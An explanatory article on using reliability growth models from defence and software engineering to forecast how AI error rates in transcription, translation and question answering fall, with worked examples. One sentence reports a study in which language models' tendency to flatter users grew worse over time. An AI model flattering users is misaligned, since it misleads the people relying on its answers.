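# Forecasting the decline of AI factual error rates with reliability growth models

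## What is being forecast, and what is a reliability growth model?

A reliability growth model is a formula for how a system's failure rate falls as testing exposes faults and engineers repair them. The United States military has published guidance on such models since 1981, and software engineers have their own versions. The error rates of AI systems that transcribe speech, translate text and answer questions have also fallen over the years. The same formulas may describe that fall and may even forecast how far it will go.

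Suppose a system now gets 5% of its facts wrong, and a hospital will not use it until it gets at most 0.1% wrong. That limit is a deployment threshold, the highest error rate at which a system may be used for a stated purpose. The forecasting question is when the system will reach the threshold, and whether its error rate could stop falling first. The rate must fall by a factor of fifty, which takes between five and six halvings. Speech recognition gives some idea of the pace. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the best systems got 20–30% of words wrong in 2005, and now get about 2% wrong on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. Over two decades, then, error rates fell roughly tenfold on read speech and perhaps threefold on spontaneous speech, though even these ratios are loose because the test recordings changed.

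### What counts as a factual error

Errors in a transcript are usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript, the text that scorers treat as correct. If a doctor dictates a twenty-word sentence and the software writes "fifty milligrams" for "fifteen milligrams", the word error rate for that sentence is 5%. The rate would also be 5% if the software's only mistake were leaving out a stray "well".

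In translation, an error is a wrong meaning, such as a lost negation or a changed date. Counting differing words measures these errors badly, because two good translations of a sentence may share few words. In question answering, an error is a false answer. A false or unsupported statement that a system presents as fact is called a hallucination. A system can avoid some hallucinations by abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. The number of false answers may therefore fall because the system abstains more often, without any gain in knowledge.

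All three tasks are subject to reference errors, which are mistakes in the answer key or transcript itself. If 0.5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect system will score an error rate of 0.5%, so nobody can use that key to confirm a rate of 0.1%.

These are all errors per item, not failures in use, and the item is a word, a sentence, a claim or a question. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines a failure as the system not providing the required service under the specified conditions. One output contains many items, so a small error rate per item can produce a large failure rate. If 2% of words are wrong and errors are independent, a twenty-word sentence has a 33% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.98²⁰). In practice mistakes cluster, which lowers the figure.

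In question answering, the share of responses that contain an error can be much higher than the share of claims that are wrong. According to Aigazine, an online news site, OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5 models, since superseded, found that GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims at a rate of 0.8%, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Not every error causes harm, however. A wrong filler word harms nobody, and a person who checks the output may catch a wrong dose.

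Forecasters can't assume that every new version will have a lower error rate. In the same figures, the share of claims that were wrong rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for its successor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, before falling with GPT-5.2.

### Why repair slows down

The US Department of Defense's handbook for weapons programmes, *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), attributes reliability growth to corrective action, meaning changes to a system's design, manufacture, operation or maintenance. Replacing a burnt-out part with an identical one gets the machine working again but doesn't change its failure rate. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) describes how software engineers record failures during testing and early operation and remove the faults that caused them.

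An example shows why progress slows. Suppose a machine has 112 faults. Two of them each cause a failure every 20 hours on average, ten each cause one every 1,000 hours, and the other hundred each cause one every 100,000 hours. Together they produce 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 failures per 1,000 hours. Engineers repair each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour therefore has a probability of e^(−λt) of still being there after t hours. Multiplying this probability by λ and summing over all the faults gives the machine's expected failure rate at that time.

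| Hours run | Faults repaired so far | Failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 111 |
| 100 | 3 | 10.7 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 75 | 0.37 |

The first three repairs remove nine tenths of the failures. The next large reduction, from 10.7 to 0.91, takes nineteen more repairs and a hundred times as much running time. Progress slows because the frequent faults appear early and the many that remain are rare. Each rare fault takes a long time to appear, and removing it prevents few failures.

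In real software, the number of faults repaired is a poor guide to how reliable a system has become, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 per year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2 per year.

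There are hints that faults in AI systems are repaired in the same order. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined problems that users reported with open-source language models. As developers solved the easy configuration problems, defects in the core software grew from 4.7% to 26.5% of the reports. These are mostly failures to run the model properly, not false answers, so they support the analogy only indirectly. According to Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) on the Russian site *TechInsider*, a Stanford study that covers behaviour more directly found that nearly half of the documented weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to flatter the user. The machine in the table does not represent this, because none of its faults ever grows.

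### Failure intensity, exposure and the conditions of use

The last column of the table shows the machine's failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of use at a given moment. The hours are its exposure, the amount of use over which we count failures. Exposure is naturally measured in miles for a car, words for a transcript, and questions for a question-answering system. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability over a number of future tasks, whereas older software definitions use operating time.

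A count of failures means little without a measure of exposure. Reported problems with Meta's Llama models fell by 68% from Llama 2 to Llama 3, according to *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, but that drop could come from fewer faults or fewer people filing reports.

Failures also arrive at random, so a model has to describe chance as well as trend. The usual tool is the non-homogeneous Poisson process, a model of randomly timed events whose average rate changes over time. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) describes it for AI. The expected number of failures over a period of use is the failure intensity added up over that period, and the actual number varies around it according to the Poisson distribution. If a machine's failure intensity falls evenly from 12 to 8 failures per 1,000 hours during 1,000 hours of testing,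 the expected count is 10. The standard deviation is the square root of 10, about 3, so a count of 7 or 13 would be unremarkable. Once engineers stop making improvements, the rate stays at its last value, according to *NHPP power law*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency.

Failures in separate stretches of use are often related, although the Poisson process assumes they are independent. A transcriber that gets a surname wrong will probably get it wrong throughout the recording. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, found this effect in road tests of self-driving cars, where they counted disengagements, the moments when a car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as the Poisson model predicts, and Pony AI's three times as much. When they corrected for this extra variation, they could no longer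 distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from zero.

A failure rate also depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in actual use, with their frequencies. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, the user would see an error rate of about 13%. With the proportions reversed, the same model's error rate would be about 41%. An error history therefore shows reliability growth only if the mix of inputs stayed roughly the same while the rate fell.

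### Three curves through the same two points

The forecast depends mostly on which shape the decline takes. Take a system with an error rate of 10% one year after development began and 5% after four years. Three curves pass exactly through both points:

- A steady percentage decline loses the same share of the remaining error each year, here about 21%, so that the rate halves every three years.
- A power-law decline falls as time to the power −α, where α is the growth exponent and a larger α means faster improvement. Here α is 0.5, and the rate halves each time the age of the project quadruples.
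- A decline to a floor approaches an error floor, a rate that the fitted curve never goes below. Here the floor is 2%, a value picked for illustration, and the part of the error above it shrinks by a constant share each year.

| Years since start | Steady percentage decline | Power-law decline | Decline to a 2% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
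| 7 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Reaches 0.1% | year 21 | year 10,000 | never |

The answer to the hospital's question is 17 more years under the steady decline, ten millennia under the power law, and never under the decline to a floor. Early data barely distinguish these curves. In year 2, the steady decline and the decline to a floor differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, while a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of more than 0.8 percentage points. Telling the two apart in that year would take about 100,000 independent questions. The curve with a floor stays below the power law for about two decades, after which the power law drops below it and keeps falling.

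Another weakness of the power law is that its forecast depends on when development is assumed to have begun. Suppose it began ten years earlier, so that the two measurements belong to years 11 and 14. The power law through them then has an exponent of about 2.9, well outside the range of zero to one that NIST gives, and it reaches 0.1% about 41 years after the 5% mark. Changing the start date does not affect the other two curves.

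A good fit does not show that a curve has the right shape. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted a growth curve to 14 days of failures in an IBM program. The curve of accumulated failures only steepened during those days, but when extended to 21 days, it had an inflection, a point where it stops steepening and begins to flatten, at about day 14.6. The data contained no evidence for this bend. Huynh also tried to infer the number of such bends from simulated histories whose true shape was known. In one group of 200 histories, the procedure settled on a single answer for 22 and was wrong for 11 of those.

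AI error rates may have a floor. In classical software models, reliability often approaches perfection as testing goes on. Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because an algorithm may contain intrinsic errors that nobody can remove. They point to a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that adds together two streams of failures, one with a falling rate and one with a fixed rate, which is the floor.

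### What researchers have and have not fitted

No published study seems to have fitted reliability growth models to factual error in all three tasks. The closest studies either fit reliability growth models to other kinds of failure or fit other models to these tasks.

Much of the work applying reliability growth models to AI concerns self-driving cars. Pan and colleagues estimated that disengagements per mile fell by 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI between December 2017 and November 2019, while Zoox's rate stayed flat. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a power law to estimate how many test miles a car needs to reach a target failure rate. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which describes a public repository of failure records, applies software growth models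 to the failure counts of a machine-learning model, which Pan and colleagues identify as an image classifier under deliberate attack. Disengagements and misclassified images are very different from false statements.

Studies of the right tasks mostly measure error against training data or computing power. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models on increasingly large portions of a dataset and found that error followed a power law, with an exponent of about 0.13 for translation and 0.30 for speech recognition. Halving the error therefore takes roughly ten times as much data for speech and more than 200 times as much for translation. Their translation measure counts wrong tokens (word fragments), not wrong meanings, and they did not test question answering. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used such curves to estimate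 that reaching target error rates would require 33 times more data for speech recognition and 971 times more for language models that work letter by letter. *OWLS* (2025) models word error rate as a power law in model size and computing power.

Developers can use these curves to estimate the improvement from more data or a larger model. Predicting when that improvement will arrive also requires a forecast of how fast data and computing power will grow. The curves also leave out the cycle of failure and repair. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, attempted a dated forecast and expected accuracy to change less dramatically in the 2020s than in the previous decade, but did not use a reliability growth model.

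The fits to speech recognition, machine translation and question answering in the sections that follow are therefore original calculations from published error rates.

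## How do defence test programmes forecast falling failure rates?

Most defence forecasts of reliability descend from a pattern that J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed in the early 1960s. Duane had failure records from machines still in development, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to a British defence manual on the Safety and Reliability Society's website. For each machine, he divided the failures so far by the test hours so far, and plotted this cumulative failure rate against the hours on logarithmic axes. The points lay close to a straight line sloping downwards.

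ReliaWiki's reference page *Duane Model* dates the first report of this pattern to 1962. In *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, Duane (1964) called the rates of improvement of these different machines "remarkably similar" and proposed using the line to predict reliability growth.

A straight line on logarithmic axes represents a power law, and its steepness is the growth exponent α. The machine's current failure intensity is lower than its cumulative failure rate, which still includes early failures. Under a power law, the current intensity is always 1 − α times the cumulative rate. Engineers often put the mean time between failures on the vertical axis instead, as in NIST's *Duane plots*. This is the reciprocal of the failure rate, so the line slopes upwards as the machine improves.

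According to the Department of Defense, later programmes did not support Duane's view that an exponent of 0.5 would suit every system. The department also objects that Duane's line does not account for chance. Engineers cannot calculate the exponent before testing begins because the model has no underlying theory from which to derive it, according to ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*.

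### Crow's statistical model

Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned Duane's line into a statistical model in the 1970s. Crow treated failures as a non-homogeneous Poisson process whose failure intensity after t hours of testing is

λβt^(β−1)

The expected number of failures by time t is λt^β, where β equals 1 − α and λ sets the overall scale. The machine is improving if β is below 1, failing at a constant rate if β is 1, and getting worse if β is above 1.

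Suppose a test lasts T hours and failures occur at times t₁ to tₙ. Crow's estimates are

β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ) and λ = n / T^β

These are maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed failure times most probable. If failures are spread evenly over the test, ln(T/t) averages about 1 and β is near 1. If failures are concentrated near the start, the average is larger and β is smaller.

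Take a 1,000-hour test with five failures:

| Failure | Test hours | Average hours per failure so far | ln(1,000/t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 150 | 50 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 800 | 160 | 0.22 |

The logarithms add up to 10.64, so β is 5/10.64, or about 0.47, and α is 0.53. The scale λ is 5/1,000^0.47, or about 0.19. At the end of the test, the failure intensity is βn/T, or 0.00235 failures per hour, so the current mean time between failures is about 425 hours. The raw average is 200 hours because it gives the failure at hour 10 the same weight as the one at hour 800. Duane's method fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of the second and third columns, and gives an α of 0.63 and a current mean time between failures of about 480 hours.

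If the trend continues, the machine will reach a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours after about 5,000 hours of testing. But five failures are very weak evidence for this forecast. A 90% confidence interval for β runs from 0.19 to 0.86. At the lower end, the machine's mean time between failures has already passed 1,000 hours, while at the upper end it will take 35 million hours of testing to get there.

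### How fast reliability grows in practice

The Department of Defense has published growth exponents from past programmes. The last two columns of this table work out what they imply.

| Type of system | Mean growth exponent | Range | Total testing needed to halve the failure rate | Total testing needed to cut it fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duane's universal value | 0.50 | – | 4 times as much | 2,500 times as much |
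| Missiles and other one-shot systems | 0.46 | 0.27–0.64 | 4.5 times | about 4,900 times |
| Systems whose use is measured in time or distance | 0.34 | 0.23–0.53 | 7.7 times | about 99,000 times |

In the previous section's hospital example, the error rate had to fall by a factor of fifty. Weapons programmes attempt much smaller reductions. In the department's records, the mean time between failures at the start of development testing averaged 30% of its mature value, with a range of 15% to 47%. Reliability therefore grew roughly threefold in a typical programme and less than sevenfold in the one that improved most.

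These exponents also apply only under certain conditions. The Army's version of Crow's model tracks growth within a single test phase, while engineers make repairs. But engineers save many repairs for a pause between phases, and reliability then jumps. A single smooth curve usually does not fit the data on both sides of the jump, although the department allows analysts to combine phases when it does. CSIAC (2013), a defence information centre, says analysts should not use the curve to predict reliability at a future milestone if design changes spoil the fit.

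Passing a test of fit is weak evidence that a growth model is right. In one of the department's examples, an aircraft had 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 failures in successive 20-hour periods. Crow's model passes the standard chi-squared test, with a score of 5.5 against a limit of 7.8. But a constant rate of 9.8 failures per period also passes, with a score of 8.4 against a limit of 9.5. With only 49 failures, this test could not establish that the aircraft was improving at all.

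Failure rates in development testing may also follow shapes other than a power law. Jaaskelainen (1982), an engineer at Nokia, examined a failure rate that falls by the same proportion from each test to the next. This exponential decline is a curve on Duane's plot, where a power law is a straight line. Jaaskelainen reported that models built on exponential change agreed well with practice.

### Growth potential, the floor in the defence method

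The power law sets no lower limit on the failure rate, but real programmes have one, partly because engineers decide not to fix some failure modes (the distinct ways in which a machine fails). For example, a fault in a bought-in component may be too expensive to remove. Most repairs also remove only part of a failure mode's rate. The Department of Defense calls the fraction removed the fix effectiveness factor. Averages for past systems ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.70.

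The growth potential is the mean time between failures that a machine would reach if testing exposed every failure mode that engineers were willing to fix, and they fixed them all with the expected effectiveness:

growth potential = M / (1 − s × d)

M is the initial mean time between failures, s is the share of the initial failure rate that comes from failure modes the engineers will fix, and d is the average fix effectiveness.

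Suppose a machine starts with 50 hours between failures, or 20 failures per 1,000 hours. Engineers will fix the failure modes responsible for 95% of those failures, and each repair cuts a mode's failure rate by 70%. The unrepaired modes still cause 1 failure per 1,000 hours, while the repaired modes go from causing 19 to causing 5.7. The lowest failure rate these repairs can reach is therefore 6.7 per 1,000 hours, which gives a growth potential of 149 hours between failures, about three times the starting value.

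A power-law plan can exceed the machine's growth potential without looking unusual. If the same machine has a first test phase of 150 hours and then improves with an exponent of 0.34, the planned curve passes the growth potential of 149 hours between failures after about 1,100 hours of testing and keeps rising. The department warns planners about this. Army evaluators recommend a goal of 60–80% of the growth potential, which is 90 to 119 hours for this machine.

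A 50-fold improvement would require s × d to be 0.98. The department considers it imprudent to plan on an s above 0.96 for most systems, and at that value even perfect repairs would yield only a 25-fold improvement. Engineers can raise the limit by replacing the bought-in component or returning to a fault they only partly fixed, and the calculation then starts again with new numbers. The department also notes that software repairs may be more effective than the historical average.

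Growth potential is easy to mistake for the reliability a machine has already achieved. The department gives a simulated example with known failure rates. The machine has 0.02 failures per hour from modes that nobody will fix and 0.10 from a hundred fixable modes, and repairs are on average 70% effective. Its true growth potential is 1/(0.02 + 0.03), or a mean of 20 hours between failures. In a 400-hour test it fails 42 times, with 10 failures from the unfixed modes and 32 from just 16 of the fixable ones.

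An older method of estimating reliability after repair discounts each of the 32 failures by the effectiveness of its fix. They then count as 7.8 failures, and the estimate is 400/(10 + 7.8), or about 22 hours between failures. This is near the machine's eventual limit, but the 84 fixable modes that have yet to appear will still cause failures. Crow's projection model adds an allowance for them, based on how often new modes were still appearing at the end of the test. Its estimate for the repaired machine is about 15 hours. Software engineers instead estimate how many undiscovered faults there are, as the next section explains.

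Both calculations need an estimate of how effective each repair is, which often comes from engineers' judgement. If the engineers overestimate it, the forecast failure rate will be too low.

### A short decline and then a constant rate

Jones (2025), in *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, argues that the power law has the wrong shape. Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, replaces its endless decline with a brief burst of early failures followed by a constant rate. The main example is 56 failures in 400 hours, a data set Crow used to illustrate reliability growth. The cumulative failure rate starts at 1.43 per hour, drops to 0.147 by the seventh failure, at hour 47.5, and changes little after that. Crow's model gives only slight growth for the same data, with a β of 0.93 and a current mean time between failures of 7.7 hours, against a raw average of 7.1.

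To isolate the early burst of failures, Jones subtracted a long-run rate of 0.135 from the cumulative rate and fitted a power law to the remainder over the first ten failures. The exponent was 0.96, which Jones describes as nearly the best possible growth. Much of this result follows from arithmetic, because once a burst of N early failures has ended, it contributes N/t to the cumulative rate at time t, and N/t falls with an exponent of exactly 1 whether or not anyone repairs anything.

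The failure rate in Crow's data is nearly constant, as one should expect when three quarters of the failures receive no repair during the test. Thirty-two of the 56 failures come from the simulated test described above, in which each mode keeps failing at the same rate because all repairs wait until the end. Ten more come from modes that nobody will fix, and only 14 come from modes that engineers repaired during the test. Crow projects that the time between failures will jump from 7.7 to 10.8 hours when the delayed repairs go in, so the flat stretch is not evidence that the failure rate has reached a permanent floor.

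Jones also analysed 13 other data sets. In all, ten of the 14 showed reliability growth, and in those ten the final cumulative rate averaged 17% of the initial one. In the other four, the final rate was two to five times the initial rate. The initial rate is an unreliable baseline because it depends only on when the first failure happened. A machine with a constant failure rate would appear to improve by this measure about 63% of the time, because first failures often come early, compared with 71% (ten of 14) in Jones's data. The size of the decline is better evidence of real improvement. Among machines with constant rates that appeared to improve, the final rate would average roughly 42% of the initial one, well above Jones's 17%.

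Jones used the first five failures in Crow's data, all of which had occurred by hour 17.6, to show that the two-phase pattern is visible early. The same five failures can be used to make a hold-out forecast, which is based on the early part of a record and checked against the later part. The table compares the total number of failures that each method predicts by hour 400.

| Method | Failures predicted by hour 400 |
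|---|---|
| Duane's line, fitted by least squares | 17 |
| Crow's maximum likelihood estimates | 99 |
| Jones's two-phase model | 80 |
| Actual number | 56 |

Duane's and Crow's methods assume the same power law and differ only in how they fit it, yet one prediction is almost six times the other. Forecasts over a shorter period are more accurate. From the 29 failures in the first 200 hours, Crow's model predicts 24 more in the next 200 hours, and 27 occurred. However, assuming no reliability growth gives 29, which is slightly closer.

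*A General Framework for Learning Curve Reliability Growth Models* also reports this instability. In its numerical trials, a system's ultimate performance was hard to estimate from early failures, and maximum likelihood estimates were unstable when tests were short and few systems were on test. Woods, of the Naval Postgraduate School, found in simulations that models that pool all failures since testing began, including AMSAA's, were more biased than models that do not.

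### The track record

The Pentagon asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to examine these methods. Its expert panel considered three uses of the models in *Reliability Growth* (2015). The panel found them reasonable for deciding how much testing to plan, provided the assumed growth is plausible for similar systems. It also accepted them for tracking reliability during development, but doubted they were clearly better at this than ordinary regression.

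The panel did not support using the models without comprehensive validation to predict when a system would reach its required reliability, or how reliable it would be on a future date. It expected that validation would regularly show that the models cannot predict "past the very near future". This was expert opinion, since nobody had yet done the validation, but the panel gave reasons for it. Hours of testing are often a poor predictor of reliability, and the models generally ignore test conditions. If engineers test a machine in the cold, fix what fails and then test it in the heat, its measured reliability may fall even though it has fewer faults. The power law also has reliability rising continuously during a test, even when nobody changes the design.

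The panel described systems that failed more times in their first development test than planners had expected in the whole series of tests, and called this a "too common outcome". It also described programmes in which reliability stalled well below its target while new failure modes kept appearing.

Many weapons also missed their final reliability requirements. According to the National Research Council, 30% of 170 systems that the Pentagon's operational test office had overseen since 1985 had not demonstrated the required reliability. Half of 52 systems evaluated between 2006 and 2011 fell short, though the Pentagon cancelled none of them. For the most expensive programmes, the share of operational tests that met their reliability requirements fell from 41% in 1985–1990 to 20% in 1996–2000.

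These figures count missed requirements, not wrong forecasts. A model may correctly predict that a weapon will fall short, and the weapon may go into service anyway. Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon official, told the panel that the problem became very serious after reforms in the mid-1990s eliminated military standards and led to severe staff cuts. Too much faith in reliability growth may also have contributed. According to the National Research Council, critics of one earlier standard complained that it expected about 70% of a system's reliability to come from growth during testing and only 30% from the original design.

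Defenders of the models can reply that the Department of Defense had already described planned curves in 2011 as "only targets", which a programme reaches only if engineers make enough effective repairs. Extending a fitted curve shows what to expect if test conditions and engineering effort stay the same and no large group of delayed repairs is due. The department attributed many failures in operational testing to weapons being too unreliable when they entered development testing, which better design could have prevented.

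On this view, the curve is most useful when a programme departs from it. In one of the department's examples, a system should reach 70 hours between failures after 1,875 hours of testing, with a growth exponent of 0.25. The planned value at hour 1,000 is about 60 hours. Analysts simulated 2,500 test histories that followed the plan, and in a fifth of them the estimate at hour 1,000 was about 46 hours or less. The department therefore treats a real estimate that low as strong statistical evidence of trouble and a signal for managers to intervene. This overstates the evidence, because one in five programmes that were on plan would also produce an estimate that low.

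The Pentagon has kept the method. It revalidated its handbook in April 2016, the year after the panel's report, according to the handbook's catalogue entry. In *Reliability Growth Guidance 3.0*, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, asks programmes to provide growth curves and justify their assumed repair rates. The panel had called the requirement to draw up and revise such curves "eminently reasonable".

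Programme managers control the testing and repairs that the curve depends on, so the defenders' reply works well for planning and for raising alarms. It is less useful for long-range forecasting, because the forecast holds only if engineering effort and test conditions stay the same, and a history of failure rates alone is not enough to predict whether they will.

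## How do software models account for faults not yet found?

Software fails when an input reaches a mistake in the code, not because it wears out, so most of its future failures will come from mistakes that are already there. Software engineers therefore try to estimate how many faults remain and how often each will cause a failure. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, distinguishes a fault, the cause, from a failure, the loss of service that a user notices. Derek Jones's blog post *Good enough reliability models* (The Shape of Code, 2024) describes how one leads to the other. A developer makes a mistake, a user supplies an input that triggers it, which can happen years later, and the wrong behaviour spreads far enough through the program for someone to see it.

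The first software reliability models date from the early 1970s. They differ mainly in their assumptions about the faults still in the program, which determine how much each repair lowers the predicted failure rate.

### A finite stock of equal faults

Jelinski and Moranda's model of 1972 starts with N faults. Each causes failures at the same rate φ, and engineers remove each one the first time it does so. Before the i-th failure, i − 1 faults have gone, so the program's failure rate is

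φ(N − (i − 1))

If a program starts with N faults that cause failures equally often, and each repair removes one fault, then every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount and the program has none left after N repairs. With 100 faults that each cause a failure every 1,000 hours on average, the first failure comes after an average of 10 hours. Once 50 faults have been fixed, the average wait is 20 hours, and when only one remains, it is 1,000 hours.

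Goel and Okumoto replaced this staircase with a smooth curve in 1979. Their model is a non-homogeneous Poisson process in which the expected number of failures by time t is a(1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the expected number of failures if testing never ended and b is the rate at which testing finds each fault. The failure intensity, abe^(−bt), approaches zero, falling by the same percentage in every hour of testing, like the steady percentage decline in the hospital example.

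### Repairs that are worth less and less

Musa and Okumoto's model drops the assumption that faults are equal. Each failure and its repair lower the intensity by a constant proportion instead of a constant amount, so early repairs achieve the most. The failure intensity is

λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt)

where λ₀ is the starting intensity and θ is roughly the proportion that each repair removes. The expected number of failures by time t is (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt), which grows without limit, so the program never runs out of faults. After long testing, the intensity is inversely proportional to t, and halving it takes twice as much total testing. That is a growth exponent of 1, still faster than any in the defence records.

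In an example record from Lyu, a program fails 24 times in 72 hours of testing, with 19 of the failures in the first 40 hours. Maximum likelihood gives a = 31 and b = 0.021 per hour for Goel-Okumoto, and λ₀ = 0.66 per hour and θ = 0.052 for Musa-Okumoto. The table extends both curves to show how much the choice of model matters.

| Hours of testing | Goel-Okumoto: failures so far | Goel-Okumoto: failures per 1,000 hours | Musa-Okumoto: failures so far | Musa-Okumoto: failures per 1,000 hours |
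|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 24 | 144 | 24 | 191 |
| 144 | 29 | 32 | 34 | 112 |
| 720 | 31 | 0.0002 | 63 | 26 |

After ten times as much testing, the failure rates predicted by the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Reducing the failure rate to one-fiftieth of its level at hour 72 would take another 189 hours of testing under Goel-Okumoto and almost 5,000 under Musa-Okumoto. The 24 recorded failure times give little basis for choosing between the models, because they are only about 1.4 times as probable under Goel-Okumoto as under Musa-Okumoto.

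### Late starts and bad repairs

Both curves are steepest at the beginning. In some projects, testers need time to learn the program or cannot reach most of it until they have cleared a few blocking faults, so failures become more frequent before they become rarer. S-shaped models allow for this. In the common version, the expected number of failures by time t is a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)). The failure intensity, ab²te^(−bt), starts at zero, peaks at t = 1/b and then falls almost exponentially. The model's long-run forecasts are as optimistic as those of Goel-Okumoto.

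A forecast made before the failure rate starts to fall can be badly wrong. Suppose an analyst had fitted the models to Lyu's example at hour 40. The first 19 failures came at a nearly steady pace, so Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto both reduce to a constant failure rate. They predict 15 more failures by hour 72, but only 5 occurred. The S-shaped curve predicts 5.3, but the analyst would have had little reason to pick it, since it makes the first 19 failure times about 12 times less probable than a constant rate does. One short record can't establish which model is better in general, but this one shows that the model that best fits past failures can give a worse forecast.

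All these models also assume that repairs work. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, includes a version by Goel and Okumoto for imperfect debugging, in which the failure rate before the i-th failure is

φ(N − p(i − 1))

and p is the probability that a repair succeeds. If p is 0.8, clearing 100 faults takes 125 failures on average.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. If each repair has probability p of removing the original fault and probability r of introducing another, it removes p − r faults on average. With p at 0.8 and r at 0.2, a program that starts with 100 faults fails about 167 times before it is clean. If r is as large as p, the program never improves. New features also add faults, however well the repairs go. Suppose they add two faults per 1,000 hours, and engineers repair every fault perfectly when it first causes a failure. The failure rate then settles at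 two per 1,000 hours, because engineers are removing faults as fast as new features add them.

### Why a fault count says little about the failure rate

Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM products is the standard evidence that some faults cause failures far more often than others. IBM could observe faults that surface only once in 5,000 years of running time because it had many customers. If 10,000 installations run a program around the clock, such a fault causes about two failures a year across all of them, but a single customer will almost certainly never encounter it.

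Adams asked whether customers should install fixes for problems they had not yet had. Most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which showed up early in a product's life. Each fix could also introduce a new error. Adams judged that once the code had accumulated hundreds of months of use, the typical customer would do better to fix most faults only after they caused trouble.

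Finite-stock models are too optimistic when some faults cause failures more often than others. The machine in the first section had 112 faults: two frequent, ten occasional and a hundred rare. On average, engineers have found 3.0 of them by hour 100 and 9.3 by hour 1,000. A Goel-Okumoto curve through those two points puts the total at 9.5, which leaves 0.2 of a fault to find. That total covers only the faults that testing could reach. About 103 actually remain, and 12 of them will cause failures by hour 10,000.

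The structure of programs helps explain why failure rates vary so much. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, model a program as a tree of decisions. If code lies behind ten decisions that each lead toward it half the time, the program reaches it about once in 1,000 runs. With twenty such decisions, the program reaches it about once in a million runs. Multiplying many varying probabilities tends to produce a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve.

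They checked this on a program of more than 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, with known faults they could switch on. Those faults' failure rates came close to the predicted distribution. Changing the mix of inputs hardly changed the overall spread of the rates at which pieces of code ran, but it could raise or lower the rate for an individual piece tenfold, so a fault that is rare for one user may be common for another.

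Mullen had earlier estimated σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms of the failure rates, at between 2.6 and 3.5 for two versions of the Stratus operating system and five releases of an IBM product. When σ is 3, about two thirds of the faults have failure rates between one twentieth of the median and 20 times the median. Within this group, the most frequent fault causes 400 times as many failures as the rarest.

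### A limit that needs no failure rates

Even if nobody can know how often the remaining faults will cause failures, an engineer can still ask how bad they could be. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) summarise their earlier answer in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*.

Take one fault that causes failures at rate φ. The probability that it has caused none during exposure t, and so is still in the program, is e^(−φt). Its expected contribution to the failure intensity after that exposure is therefore

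φe^(−φt)

A frequent fault contributes little because testing has almost certainly exposed it, and a very rare fault contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies in between. The derivative with respect to φ is (1 − φt)e^(−φt), which is zero when φ = 1/t. Substituting that value gives a maximum of 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. A program with N faults therefore has an expected failure intensity of at most

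N / (e·t)

With 1,000 faults and a million demands (separate requests to the program), the bound is 1,000/2,718,000, or about 3.7 failures per 10,000 demands. Doubling the number of demands halves the bound. Calculating it requires no failure records or choice of growth curve.

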